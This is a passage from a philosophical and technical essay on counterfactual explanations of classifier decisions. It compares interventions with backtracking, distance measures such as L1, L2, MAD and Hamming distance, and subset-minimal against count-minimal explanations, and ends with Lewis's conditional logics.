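This simplicity justifies changing one feature while holding the rest fixed. Suppose someone types a new salary into the loan classifier and runs it again. The typed value alone now determines the salary entry, whatever the applicant's employer pays. The edit affects the decision only through that entry, and it leaves the other entries and the classifier's rule unchanged, so all four of Woodward's conditions hold by construction. When Wachter and colleagues added that "all other variables remained constant", they were describing an intervention on the classifier's input,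 whether or not the applicant could ever change in that way. Changing the entry for Alice's sex is an intervention in the same sense. Philosophers disagree about whether sex or race can be a cause at all, because it is hard to say what intervening on them would mean, but changing an entry in a form doesn't raise that difficulty.

### When one feature moves another

The justification for changing variables separately applies to the applicant's file, not to the applicant. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows what goes wrong when someone treats a true statement about the file as advice to the applicant.

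Their applicant earns 75,000 dollars a year and has 25,000 dollars in the bank. The lender computes a score, salary plus five times the bank balance, and grants a loan if the score reaches 225,000. Her score is $75{,}000 + 5 \times 25{,}000 = 200{,}000$, so she is 25,000 short. She would need a salary of 100,000 dollars if her balance were held fixed, or a balance of 30,000 dollars if her salary were held fixed.

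But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary. Writing $X_1$ for salary and $X_2$ for the balance, the equation is

$$X_2 = 0.3\,X_1 + U_2$$

where $U_2$ stands for everything else that affects her balance. An equation of this kind, which gives a variable as a function of its causes, is a *structural equation*, and a set of them is a structural causal model. Finding out what a raise would do takes three steps, which Karimi and colleagues adopt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. First, use the actual values to work out the background: $U_2 = 25{,}000 - 22{,}500 = 2{,}500$. Second, replace the equation for the variable being set, here the salary, with its new value. Third, compute everything else from the remaining equations. With a salary of 85,000, her balance becomes $25{,}500 + 2{,}500 = 28{,}000$, and her score is $85{,}000 + 140{,}000 = 225{,}000$. Each extra dollar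 of salary raises the score by $1 + 5 \times 0.3 = 2.5$, so a raise of 10,000 is enough to make up the 25,000.

| What happens | Variables someone must set | Salary | Balance | Features that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary rises, balance stays put | salary and balance | 100,000 | 25,000 | salary |
| Balance rises | balance | 75,000 | 30,000 | balance |
| Salary rises, savings follow | salary | 85,000 | 28,000 | salary and balance |

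Setting few variables and changing few features are separate requirements, and they rank the first and last rows in opposite orders. The raise to 85,000 sets one variable but changes two features. The raise to 100,000 changes only one feature, but to produce exactly that input she would have to set two variables, because she must also stop her savings from growing. Hamming distance counts changed features (the last column), so it treats the raise to 85,000 as the larger change, although it is the more natural one.

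The sentence "if your salary had been 85,000, you would have got the loan" is false of the classifier when every other entry is held fixed, since the score would be only 210,000. But it is true of what would follow from a real raise. The result of minimal departure therefore depends on whether "everything else" means the other features or the other causes.

Karimi and colleagues prove when the two readings agree. Someone who acts only on the features that an ordinary counterfactual explanation changes will in general reach the input it describes if and only if none of those features affects other features. Ignoring such effects leads to advice to do more than necessary in the salary case, and it can also lead to advice that fails. In another of their examples, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at that altitude. But the air is cooler there, perhaps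 by one degree per hundred metres, so the predicted yield may not improve.

They propose to search for the set of interventions that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest input. For the loan applicant, they measure effort by how far each variable is deliberately moved, relative to its range. The raise of 10,000 then takes about half as much effort as adding 5,000 to the balance, although it leads to an input further from her original one.

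The set of interventions that takes the least effort is not always the smallest. In data on German borrowers, a 32-year-old man was refused a loan of 1,938 (the currency is given as dollars). The nearest accepted input differed from his own only in age, which would have had to be 38. The plan that took the least effort was to wait one year and ask for 800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. This plan sets two variables and changes three features, but by Karimi and colleagues' measure it took 42 per cent less effort than waiting until he was 38. Across 50 rejected people, the plans derived from nearest inputs took on average 39 per cent more effort than the least-effort interventions under one type of classifier and 65 per cent more under another. Some of this advantage is built into the comparison, because the new method minimises the same measure of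 effort that Karimi and colleagues use to score both methods. The size of the gap is informative only to the extent that this measure reflects what people find hard.

We must also decide what form an intervention takes. Woodward's second condition cuts a variable off from its usual causes, but someone who borrows from her family to improve her bank balance does not stop saving. Karimi and colleagues call a change *additive* when the usual causes continue to operate. Suppose that the applicant gets a raise of 5,000 and a gift of 2,500. If the gift adds to her savings, her balance is 29,000 and her score is exactly 225,000. If the model instead fixes her balance at 27,500, her score is 217,500 and she does not get the loan. Actions also do not always correspond to single variables. A new job, for example, can change someone's income and her length of employment at once.

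### Backtracking instead of intervening

All this assumes that a counterfactual begins with breaking a causal link. The backtracking reading leaves every link intact and looks for different background conditions that would have made the "if" clause true. To turn this reading into a method, von Kügelgen and colleagues add to a structural causal model a probability for every alternative set of background conditions $u^*$, given the actual set $u$. Alternatives closer to $u$ usually get more probability. They then keep only the alternatives that make the "if" clause true, and compute the other variables from the model's unchanged equations.

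The results can differ in the changed variable's effects as well as its causes. In their example, $Y$ is the sum of $X$ and a background quantity. Suppose we add a third variable $Z$, which is the sum of $X$, $Y$ and its own background quantity, and the actual values of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are 1, 2 and 2. If an intervention sets $Y$ to 3, $X$ stays at 1 and $Z$ rises to 3. If instead $Y$ is 3 because $X$ is 2, $Z$ is 4.

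For a classifier, von Kügelgen and colleagues propose to explain the decision $y$ by comparing the instance $x$ with the input most likely to lie behind a different decision $y^*$:

$$x^* \in \arg\max_{x'} P_B(x' \mid y^*, x, y)$$

Here $P_B$ is the probability that results from the procedure above. They point out that the method of Wachter and colleagues changes some features and holds all the others fixed, regardless of how the features are connected, so it neither intervenes on a causal model of the applicant nor backtracks in one. In their view, interventions are right for advice about what to do, while backtracking is promising for understanding, diagnosing or contesting a decision. Woodward accepts both. They quote him from 2021: "The two kinds of counterfactuals are just different, with different truth conditions." Ordinary speakers also seem to use both. In experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg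 and colleagues, people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a counterfactual event, and mostly did not when asked about its effects.

However, backtracking does not suit every challenge to a decision. Someone who suspects that her race counted against her wants to know whether the classifier responds to that entry, which can be tested by changing it and holding the others fixed. A backtracking search would also change whatever usually goes with race, so it would not separate the effect of the race entry from the effects of the other changes.

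Backtracking gives another reason to distrust the one-feature answer in the salary example. The background conditions there are the applicant's earning power, which equals her salary of 75,000, and the 2,500 in $U_2$. Raising earning power by 10,000 leads to the loan, and so does raising $U_2$ by 5,000. A salary of 100,000 with an unchanged balance requires changing both, with earning power 25,000 higher and $U_2$ 7,500 lower. Counting background changes therefore gives the same order as counting interventions, and the opposite order from counting features.

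The method does not itself favour short explanations, though. To keep explanations concise, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest naming at most $k$ features and requiring that the named changes be sufficiently probable. The limit on features comes from a separate premise about readers, as it did for Lewis.

More recent work has tried to combine the two readings or to choose between them case by case. Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that if the background can be recovered exactly from the features, one of the backtracking solutions is always the same as the interventional one. They start from the input that an intervention would produce and work out which background would have produced it with all the equations intact, as in the calculation of 25,000 more and 7,500 less. This proves that such a background exists, but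 not that a backtracking search would select it.

Their own method, BRACE, minimises the distance between the inputs plus $\lambda$ times the distance between the backgrounds. They tested it on a 24-year-old woman who wanted to borrow 4,308 dollars over 48 months. A classifier had labelled her high-risk.

| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest input | 24 | 4,308 | 32.8 | one |
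| Cheapest intervention | 24 | 4,308 | 32.8 | one |
| BRACE, $\lambda = 1.2$ | 24 | 3,736 | 33.3 | two |
| Nearest background | 27.2 | 2,727 | 35.7 | three |

Fatemi and colleagues prefer the two-feature answer to the one-feature answers because it is easier to carry out. Paying back the full loan in 32.8 months raises her monthly payment by 46 per cent, while their answer raises it by 25 per cent. This is a fair objection to judging explanations by the number of features alone. But the three-feature answer does better still by the same standard, since 2,727 dollars over 35.7 months comes to about 76 dollars a month, less than the 90 she would have paid originally. They reject that answer because it changes every feature they allowed to vary, so they are not applying the standard of affordability they used against the one-feature answers.

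*Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (De Aguas and Jullum, 2026) lets the modeller choose which background conditions may differ and fixes the rest. In the example with $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, allowing only the background of $Y$ to vary gives the same values as an intervention. Allowing only the background of $X$ to vary gives the backtracking answer with $Z$ at 4. Allowing only the background of $Z$ to vary gives no answer, because no change to $Z$ could make $Y$ equal 3. Unrestricted backtracking also varies the background of $Z$, which adds unnecessary uncertainty.

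An explanation with a narrow scope can still change several features. De Aguas and Jullum applied their method to Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and allowed only the background of education to vary. Among the alternatives that reversed an unfavourable prediction, education was higher with an average probability of 0.996. Working hours were also higher with a probability of 0.766, and occupation was different with a probability of 0.633, because education influences both in their model. These figures come from a setting that ignores closeness to the actual background, and from a causal graph taken from earlier work, not established from the data. The data also cannot determine how probable each alternative background is, so the modeller has to choose these probabilities. De Aguas and Jullum recommend reporting how the results change with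 that choice.

### Does one changed input explain anything?

Even where changing a feature separately is legitimate, it may not explain much. White and d'Avila Garcez accept Woodward's account and use it to criticise the usual form of counterfactual explanation. In their example, a bank rejects Mr Jones, who earns 32,000 dollars, and tells him that 35,000 would have been enough. He cannot tell whether the classifier ignores salary below 35,000, or whether 34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. Woodward requires a generalisation as well as a changed value, and the bank has given Mr Jones only the changed value. Similarly, a physicist who listed a few counterfactual cases without looking for the equation behind them would not have explained much.

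Their program CLEAR addresses this by supplying an equation. It generates many inputs around the instance, queries the classifier on each, and fits a regression to the results. For one person in the Adult data, the classifier gave a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the marital status to "married" raised the probability to 0.57, while the fitted equation predicted 0.61. CLEAR reports the difference of 0.04 so that users can see how far to trust the equation.

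One can defend the bank's statement by pointing out that it reports exactly one value of the classifier's own function, which is a generalisation, while the fitted equation covers more cases but gets some of them slightly wrong. This defends the statement's truth, but Woodward's definition makes the generalisation part of the explanation, and Mr Jones still doesn't have the function. A better defence starts from what the person wants to do. White and d'Avila Garcez concede that an accurate equation may be too complex for non-technical users, and that a bank customer may only want to know which features mattered most. One changed value can be enough for someone checking whether the bank has her income right. Sometimes the whole generalisation is short. The rule of the three-feature loan classifier, for example, fits into one sentence, and an applicant who knows it needs no list of counterfactuals.

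Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, holds counterfactual explanations to a weaker standard than full explanation in Woodward's sense. He asks whether they correctly identify causes of the decision, and whether they identify all of them. He uses Woodward's definition, on which $X$ is a *direct cause* of $Y$, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on $X$ changes $Y$ while all the other variables in the set keep fixed values. Baron holds these other variables at their actual values. When an explanation changes several features, he treats the group as a single variable and each feature in it as part of a cause. Every correct counterfactual explanation then identifies some cause, however many features it changes.

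It may still leave causes out, because methods that look for the nearest input ignore features that would reverse the decision only at more distant values. Baron imagines a bank that deliberately chooses a distance measure on which any change of race counts as large. Its explanations would all be true but would never mention race. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know that nothing is missing, so Baron proposes giving people two lists, one of all the causes and one of practical suggestions. The list of causes may be very long, so he would put it in a searchable database. He leaves open whether anyone could compute the full list for a large model, since the number of possible groups of features doubles with each added feature.

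He also answers the objection that Woodward's test requires changing features separately when some of them depend on one another. Dependent features can be grouped and changed together. This respects the dependence but gives up on identifying which feature in the group made the difference. If every feature depends on the others, the only group contains them all.

Testing features as a group creates another problem, which Baron does not discuss. In the three-feature loan example, the applicant with EU citizenship but neither the job nor the salary would be accepted if her job and citizenship both changed. Her citizenship therefore counts as part of a cause, even though changing it alone would make no difference. Her shoe size would count too if the bank recorded it, since any feature can be paired with the job. To exclude such features, the definition needs subset-minimality, the condition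 that no smaller group within the group would have been enough. With that condition, her list of causes contains the job and the salary, each on its own. The list for the applicant who has none of the three contains the job on its own, and salary together with citizenship. Woodward's test thus supports leaving unnecessary features out of each group, but it gives no reason to report only the shortest entry on the list. For the second applicant, doing so would hide the fact that her citizenship mattered.

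## Choosing a measure of small change

A program that looks for the nearest input with a different decision needs a formula for "nearest", and neither Lewis nor Woodward supplies one. It could count the changed features, or it could compare sets of changed features by inclusion, as subset-minimality does. Both options ignore how far a value moves. Anyone who thinks that an extra £1 of income is a smaller change than an extra £15,000 will want a measure that adds up amounts. The two usual ones are

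$$d_1(v, x) = \sum_i |x_i - v_i| \qquad\qquad d_2(v, x) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - v_i)^2}$$

where $v$ is the instance and $x$ is some other input. The sum of absolute changes, $d_1$, is the *L1* or Manhattan distance, the length of a walk along a grid of streets. The *L2* or Euclidean distance, $d_2$, is the length of a straight line.

For yes-or-no features written as 0 and 1, every difference is 0 or 1. L1 then equals the number of changed features, and L2 is the square root of that number, so all three measures rank the inputs in the same order. They can disagree only when some feature can change by different amounts, which never happened with the three-feature loan classifier.

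Papers use the word "sparse" in different senses. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, distinguishes *proximity*, the distance between the counterfactual and the instance, from *sparsity*, the number of features that changed. *FCx* (2026), which presents a method for generating counterfactuals, also defines sparsity as the number of changed features. But *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) calls any counterfactual sparse if it minimises a distance of this family, usually L1 or L2, and minimising L2 distance can change every feature.

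### A score that must rise by 1

Suppose a classifier accepts applicants whose score reaches a threshold. The score is a weighted sum of three numerical features, with weights 3, 2 and 2, and an applicant is 1 point short. If $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$ are the changes to her features, she needs

$$3\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 + 2\delta_3 = 1$$

Minimizing L2 distance spreads the change over all three features in proportion to their weights, which gives $3/17$, $2/17$ and $2/17$. Because L2 squares each change, moving a feature by 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the sum of squares. The first small step in any feature therefore adds almost nothing to the sum, so the smallest sum always comes from changing every feature that affects the score.

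L1 distance weights a unit of change equally in every feature. One unit of feature 1 raises the score by 3 points, while one unit of either other feature raises it by only 2, so the smallest sufficient change under L1 is to feature 1 alone. Counting the changed features instead gives a three-way tie, because changing any one feature by enough will do.

| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Features changed | L1 | L2 |
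|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over all three | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.41 | **0.24** |
| Feature 1 only | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | **1** | **0.33** | 0.33 |
| Feature 2 only | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | **1** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Feature 3 only | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | **1** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Bold marks the smallest value in each column. Inclusion gives the same result as counting here. Each one-feature answer qualifies under inclusion, but the spread answer does not, because changing feature 1 alone would have been enough.

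Minimizing L1 changes only one feature here, but it can sometimes change several. Suppose that feature 1 can rise by at most 0.2, perhaps because it is a percentage already near 100. The smallest change under L1 is then to raise both features by 0.2, for a total of 0.4, because changing feature 2 alone would take 0.5. Changing feature 2 alone is still the smaller change if we count the features changed. Minimizing L1 can also spread a change across features when each further unit of a feature adds less to the score than the one before.

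Counting is crude. *NICE* (2021), which proposes a search method, reports the criticism that the number of changed features is "a very rough measure of distance". Amgoud and Cooper give an example with categories, in which a classifier recommends the beach whenever the weather is hot. Changing "hot" to either "mild" or "freezing" changes the recommendation. A count treats these answers as equal, but a distance that puts "mild" closer than "freezing" to "hot" leaves only "mild".

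*On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) combines the two measures, using a weighted combination of L1 distance and the number of changed features. In the case where feature 1 can rise by only 0.2, suppose we add a penalty $c$ to the L1 distance for each changed feature. The total is $0.4 + 2c$ for the two-feature answer and $0.5 + c$ for the one-feature answer, so the one-feature answer has the lower total whenever $c$ is greater than 0.1. Choosing $c$ means deciding how much extra L1 distance to accept in order to change one fewer feature.

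### Dividing by the typical deviation

L1 and L2 both depend on units. If a bank records income in pence instead of pounds, every change in income becomes a hundred times larger. Wachter and colleagues deal with this by dividing each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD) in the data. For feature $k$, with $X_{j,k}$ as the value for person $j$,

$$\text{MAD}_k = \text{median}_j \left( \left| X_{j,k} - \text{median}_l (X_{l,k}) \right| \right)$$

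and the distance is

$$d(v, x) = \sum_k \frac{|v_k - x_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Suppose five people earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000. The median is £30,000, and their distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £170,000. The median of these distances, the MAD, is £10,000, so a rise from £30,000 to £45,000 counts as 1.5. The standard deviation, the more usual measure of spread, would be about £69,000, almost entirely because of one person. Wachter and colleagues say they use the MAD partly because it resists such outliers, and partly because a feature that varies widely from person to person should be able to change a good deal without making the counterfactual seem remote.

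They expect the formula to yield few changes because L1, when paired with a suitable cost function, tends to produce solutions in which most entries are zero, meaning that most features stay the same. They want few changes for the reader's sake, because such explanations are easier to communicate and understand. They call the formula a sensible first choice, to be refined for each subject and task, and note that philosophers have long debated how to measure the distance between worlds without consensus.

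They compared three distances on a small neural network that predicts first-year grades at law school from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score. The question was what would have had to be different for a student to get an average prediction. At first the search gave race, which the data record as 0 or 1, meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran it once with race fixed at each permitted value and kept the closer result. These are the answers for a white student with an above-average prediction, whose race stays the same in all of them:

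| Distance | GPA | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 3.1 | 39.0 |
| L2, no scaling | 1.5 | 38.4 |
| L2, scaled by standard deviation | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| L1, scaled by MAD | 3.1 | 34.0 |

Without scaling, minimizing the L2 distance halves the GPA and barely changes the exam score, because GPA has a much smaller range and even a drastic change in it adds little to the distance. Most of the improvement comes from scaling. Switching from L2 to L1 then removes the last 0.1 of change in the GPA, so only the exam score changes.

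For the two black students in the comparison, the L1 answer changes both the exam score and the student's race. Wachter and colleagues treat this as evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. If a higher exam score alone could have brought these students up to the average, an answer that changed as few variables as possible would have left race out and hidden this evidence.

Russell (2019), one of the three people who proposed the formula, points out in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* that it fails for yes-or-no features. The median of such a feature is its more common value, so most people's distance from the median is zero. The MAD is then also zero, and the formula can't divide by it. Russell uses a multiple of the standard deviation for these features instead. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021)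 reports results for the two kinds of feature separately, with a count for categorical features and an L1 distance for standardised numerical ones.

Wachter and colleagues also connect L1 with checking a file for mistakes, one of the uses they have in mind. They suggest treating errors in different entries as independent and as following a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size. The most probable set of errors that could have caused the decision is then the one with the smallest weighted L1 distance.

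Different assumptions about errors would favour counting the changed features. If a clerk copies a figure from someone else's file, an error of £15,000 may be no less likely than one of £150. If every entry has the same small chance of being wrong, and a wrong entry is equally likely to show any of a thousand values, the most probable set of errors is the one with the fewest wrong entries, however large the errors are. This is a good reason to count features when the applicant is checking her records, but not when she wants advice, because someone who hopes to earn more will care a great deal whether she needs another £150 or £15,000.

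### The fewest features, or none to spare

The second loan applicant lacks the job, the salary and the citizenship, and would be accepted either with the job alone or with the other two together. Counting the changed variables selects only the job as the smallest change, whereas inclusion treats both changes as minimal because neither set of variables contains the other.

Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, gives each standard its own kind of explanation. He represents an intervention $\iota$ as a set of pairs, each made up of a feature and its new value. Writing $F(\iota)$ for the features that it changes, he compares interventions in two ways:

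$$\iota_1 \preceq^s \iota_2 \iff F(\iota_1) \subseteq F(\iota_2) \qquad\qquad \iota_1 \preceq^c \iota_2 \iff |\iota_1| \leq |\iota_2|$$

An *s-explanation* comes from an intervention that flips the decision and is subset-minimal, that is, minimal in the order $\preceq^s$. A *c-explanation* comes from one that flips the decision and is count-minimal, that is, minimal in the order $\preceq^c$. Neither order depends on the new values. For the second applicant, the change to salary and citizenship yields an s-explanation but not a c-explanation.

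Bertossi regards c-explanations as the best ones because the feature values that appear in them are exactly those with the highest *responsibility score*. A value's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest s-explanation that contains it, or 0 if no s-explanation contains it. For the second applicant, the lack of a job scores 1, and the low salary and the lack of citizenship score ½ each. Bertossi and Reyes (2021), in *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification*, explain the idea behind the score, which is that a value that can flip the decision by changing alone is a stronger influence than one that needs other values to change with it.

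This argument for counting concerns the decision itself, but it is partly circular. The score is 1 divided by a number of features, so anyone who doubts that this number measures the strength of an influence will doubt the score too. Even if we accept the score, it gives the second applicant's citizenship a responsibility of ½, while a lender who reports only c-explanations treats citizenship as having none.

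Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, require only that the set of changed features be minimal under inclusion. They define an explanation as a set of features that is *causal*, meaning that changing the whole set changes the decision, and *irreducible*, meaning that changing only part of it does not. Bertossi's s-explanation is similar, but it lets each feature in the set take any other value, whereas they give each feature a preset replacement value, such as the population average.

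In the weighted score from earlier, suppose that replacing any one of the three features with its average raises that feature by 0.2. Feature 1 then adds 0.6 to the score, and each of the others adds 0.4. The applicant needs 1 point, so the irreducible sets are features 1 and 2, and features 1 and 3. Under Bertossi's definition, any one of the features would be enough, because it could rise above the average. Anyone who says that an explanation contains nothing superfluous therefore has to specify which new values were allowed.

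When a feature can only be present or absent, its value has just one possible replacement, so this difference disappears. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, study classifiers for data of this kind, including one that predicts a person's gender from the films they have watched. They define an explanation as a set of films whose removal from the record would change the prediction, when removing only some of them would not. This definition uses inclusion to determine which sets qualify, but Ramon and colleagues then say that they are looking for the qualifying set with the fewest films.

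### Does exact match favour few changes?

Lewis's 1979 ranking gives great weight to exact match in particular facts and little or none to approximate match. This suggests an argument for changing few features. In the weighted-score example, the L2 answer matches the applicant approximately on all three features and exactly on none, while the answer that changes only feature 1 matches her exactly on the other two. If approximate match hardly counts, the one-feature answer is closer to actuality, even though its L2 distance is larger.

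No published version of this argument has turned up, though one may exist. Several works come close. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) describes Lewis's ranking but focuses on the difficulty of agreeing on an ordering of worlds. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) uses Hamming distance to define Lewis's closest world and presents it as one simple way to measure the distance the definition needs. Its states are strings of 0s and 1s, so no digit can match approximately. Amgoud and Cooper write that in "Lewisian counterfactuals" the change to the set of variables must be small, and they model this by requiring the distance to be below a threshold, but they don't derive the requirement from exact match. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) traces the search for minimal edits to Lewis's closest world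 but treats closeness as distance in general.

The argument does support inclusion. Suppose two inputs both get a different decision from the instance, and the first changes only some of the features that the second changes. The first then matches the instance on every feature the second matches and at least one more, so its region of exact match is larger however we measure size.

To get from exact match to counting changed features, we have to assume that every feature covers an equally large part of the world. Nothing in Lewis supports this, since he compares regions of space and time and never counts variables. One entry in a bank's file might summarise ten years of repayments, while another might give yesterday's balance. If we take exact match literally, changing the repayment record is worse than changing the balance, and perhaps worse than changing several recent entries together.

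Timing makes the problem worse. In Lewis's deterministic worlds, a small difference soon leads to others, so the size of the region of exact match depends mainly on how late the worlds diverge. A world in which one thing went differently in 1990 matches ours for a shorter time than a world in which five things went differently yesterday. On his ranking, the world with five recent changes would be closer to ours, provided that the changes did not add up to a large miracle. Anyone using his theory to argue for counting changes has to leave out timing and keep only the preference for exact match, applied to a list of entries with no dates.

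Even in this reduced form, the preference is hard to accept without limit, because it would rank a £15,000 rise in income as a smaller change than a £50 rise in both income and savings. If approximate match counts for a little, as Lewis thought it might, we can use it to break ties by minimising the number of changed features first and the distance second. In the weighted-score example, counting leaves three changes tied, and distance then selects the change to feature 1.

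There is also a practical case for a few large changes. For data that record several measurements over time, *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series* (2022) compares a counterfactual that makes substantial changes in a few places with one that makes minor changes to every measurement at every moment. The minor changes would score better on a similarity measure, but nobody could easily act on them. Image classifiers are an extreme case, since tiny changes to many pixels can alter the label while the picture looks the same to a person. Wachter and colleagues point out that finding such a change is mathematically the same task as finding a counterfactual. These are good reasons to avoid L2 if people are to use the explanation, and they don't depend on Lewis.

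### What counts as one feature?

Counting changed features has an advantage over L1 and L2 because the count doesn't depend on units or scale. Whether income has changed is the same if it is recorded in pence or as a logarithm. Dividing by the MAD corrects for the switch to pence but not for the logarithm. A count does, however, depend on how someone divided the description of the applicant into features.

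Suppose a form asks an applicant whether she rents her home, owns it or lives rent-free. Many classifiers accept only numbers, so an engineer may store the answer in three columns, one for each option, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If she goes from renting to owning, two columns change. The engineer might instead leave out the "rents" column and let zeros in the other two stand for renting. Going from renting to owning then changes one column, but going from owning to living rent-free still changes two. The count therefore depends on which category the engineer leaves out.

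Merging features causes the opposite problem. Suppose the bank in the three-feature loan example combines job and salary into a single "employment" feature with four values. The wasteful answer, that the first applicant would have got the loan with both the job and the salary, now changes only one feature, so it passes both the counting and inclusion tests. If the bank merges salary and citizenship instead, the second applicant's longer answer also changes only one feature and ties with the job answer.

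Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a similar example for another purpose. They list three explanations for a refusal of credit. One is that the loan amount is above average, and another is that the applicant's income is below average. The third names two features, the high and low ends of the applicant's range of FICO scores, a common American measure of creditworthiness. Counting features ranks this explanation last, but only because the data store one range as two numbers.

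Inclusion is less sensitive than counting to splitting a feature. If the three housing columns must always describe exactly one kind of housing, no valid input changes just one of them. A switch from renting to owning now changes two columns, but it is still subset-minimal if it was before the split. The split can add subset-minimal answers but never removes one. Merging features is as much a problem for inclusion as for counting, because inclusion doesn't distinguish the necessary and unnecessary parts of a change within a single feature.

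One reply is to keep the columns for the classifier but group them for the explanation, so that all the columns that encode one question count once. Russell does something close to this with weights. His data include the number of months since an applicant last fell behind on a payment, but the field can also contain special codes, such as −7 for "condition not met" and −8 for no usable records, so the difference between −7 and −8 is not one month. He gives each code its own yes-or-no column and adds constraints that stop the search from switching on several codes at once. He then sets the weights so that a switch from one code to another adds only the new code's amount to the measured change, instead of an amount for each column. Codes that are rare in the data add more.

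Weights can also make features of different kinds comparable. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* assumes that someone has scaled the features so that one unit of change takes the same effort in each. Such a scale would remove much of the difficulty, but finding it is most of the work. To compare a year of age with a thousand pounds of savings, somebody has to decide what each is worth to a particular person.

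Fernández-Loría and colleagues let users make that decision. They warn that the shortest explanation is not always the best. In their example, a system warns a man that he has a high risk of a heart attack. It would not have warned him if he were not male, but this one-feature explanation doesn't help him. In their method, the user supplies a cost for changing each set of features, and the search first tries the changes that move the score most per unit of cost. If changing sex has an infinite cost, the search may instead recommend several modest changes to his daily habits. The costs can simply express which features the user finds relevant, and need not represent money or effort.

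User-set costs answer the encoding objection, since a user can assign one joint cost to changing both ends of a FICO range. But they also remove the general preference for changing few features, because several low-cost changes can now have a lower total cost than one high-cost change. Grouping keeps that preference, but someone must decide which columns describe a single fact. The housing columns clearly do, since they all record the answer to one question on the form. It is harder to say whether a permanent job and a good salary are one fact about an applicant or two, and we can't determine this from the classifier's function.

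## Testing whether counting variables is faithful to Lewis

Lewis's account of closeness doesn't require counting variables. Counting might still fit everything he held about how counterfactuals behave in reasoning. Logicians can test this by comparing the principles that hold in all of Lewis's models with those that hold when Hamming distance determines which worlds are closest. If counting makes an extra principle true, it adds to his logic.

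### The logics VC and VCU

A *similarity model* consists of a collection of worlds and a record of which basic statements are true at each. For every world $w$, it also specifies which worlds are possible from $w$ and ranks them by closeness to $w$. Two worlds may tie, but any two must be comparable. As before, $A > C$ is true at $w$ if $C$ is true at the closest worlds where $A$ is true. If $A$ is true at none of the worlds possible from $w$, then $A > C$ is also true at $w$. A principle belongs to the logic if it is true at every world of every such model.

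Lewis gave no formal definition of similarity in his 1973 book, as *PUC-Logic* (2014) points out, so the ranking is part of the model. He offered several optional conditions on the ranking, each with its own logic. Centering, the condition that every world is closer to itself than any other world is, gives the logic VC, which Lewis treated as his official one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains that, very roughly, a principle corresponds to a condition if the rankings that meet the condition are the largest class on which the principle is valid.

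*Uniformity* is the condition that the same worlds are possible from every world. Adding it to VC gives VCU and changes the meaning of "necessarily". In VC, "necessarily $A$" means that $A$ is true at every world possible from the current one, and the possible worlds can differ from one world to another. In VCU, it means that $A$ is true at every world in the model. VCU suits classifiers because a user can enter any input after any other.

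Both logics contain another principle. Suppose that $C$ would have been true if $A$ had been, and that $B$ might have been true in that case. Then $C$ would have been true if $A$ and $B$ had both been true. The principle depends on every two worlds being comparable. It is consistent with the loan example, where the applicant would be accepted with the higher salary but not with the higher salary and no citizenship. She keeps her citizenship in the closest world with the higher salary, so it is false that she might have lost it if her salary had been higher.

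### Counting shared values

Liu and Lorini put a specific ranking into this framework. For two inputs $s$ and $s'$ and a finite set of yes-or-no features $X$, similarity is the number of features in $X$ on which the inputs agree:

$$\text{sim}(s, s', X) = |\{\, p \in X : s \text{ and } s' \text{ agree on } p \,\}|$$

Subtracting this from the size of $X$ gives a distance, and if $X$ contains every feature, that distance is Hamming distance.

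Their conditional, "if $A$ had been true, $C$ would have been true, relative to $X$", works in two steps. Find the largest number $k$ of features in $X$ that can keep their actual values while $A$ is true. Then check that $C$ is true at every input that makes $A$ true and keeps $k$ of those values. In symbols,

$$A \Rightarrow_X C \;:=\; \bigwedge_{0 \le k \le |X|} \Big( \text{maxSim}(A, X, k) \to \bigwedge_{Y \subseteq X,\ |Y| = k} [Y](A \to C) \Big)$$

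Here $\text{maxSim}(A, X, k)$ means that $k$ is that largest number, and $[Y]$ means "at every input that agrees with this one on the features in $Y$".

The classifier rejects Alice, although she has a job, because she is neither male nor a property owner. Changing either her sex or her ownership of property would be enough for her to be accepted, and would leave her other three features the same. So it is true that if she had been accepted, she would have been a man or a property owner, but false that she would have been a property owner.

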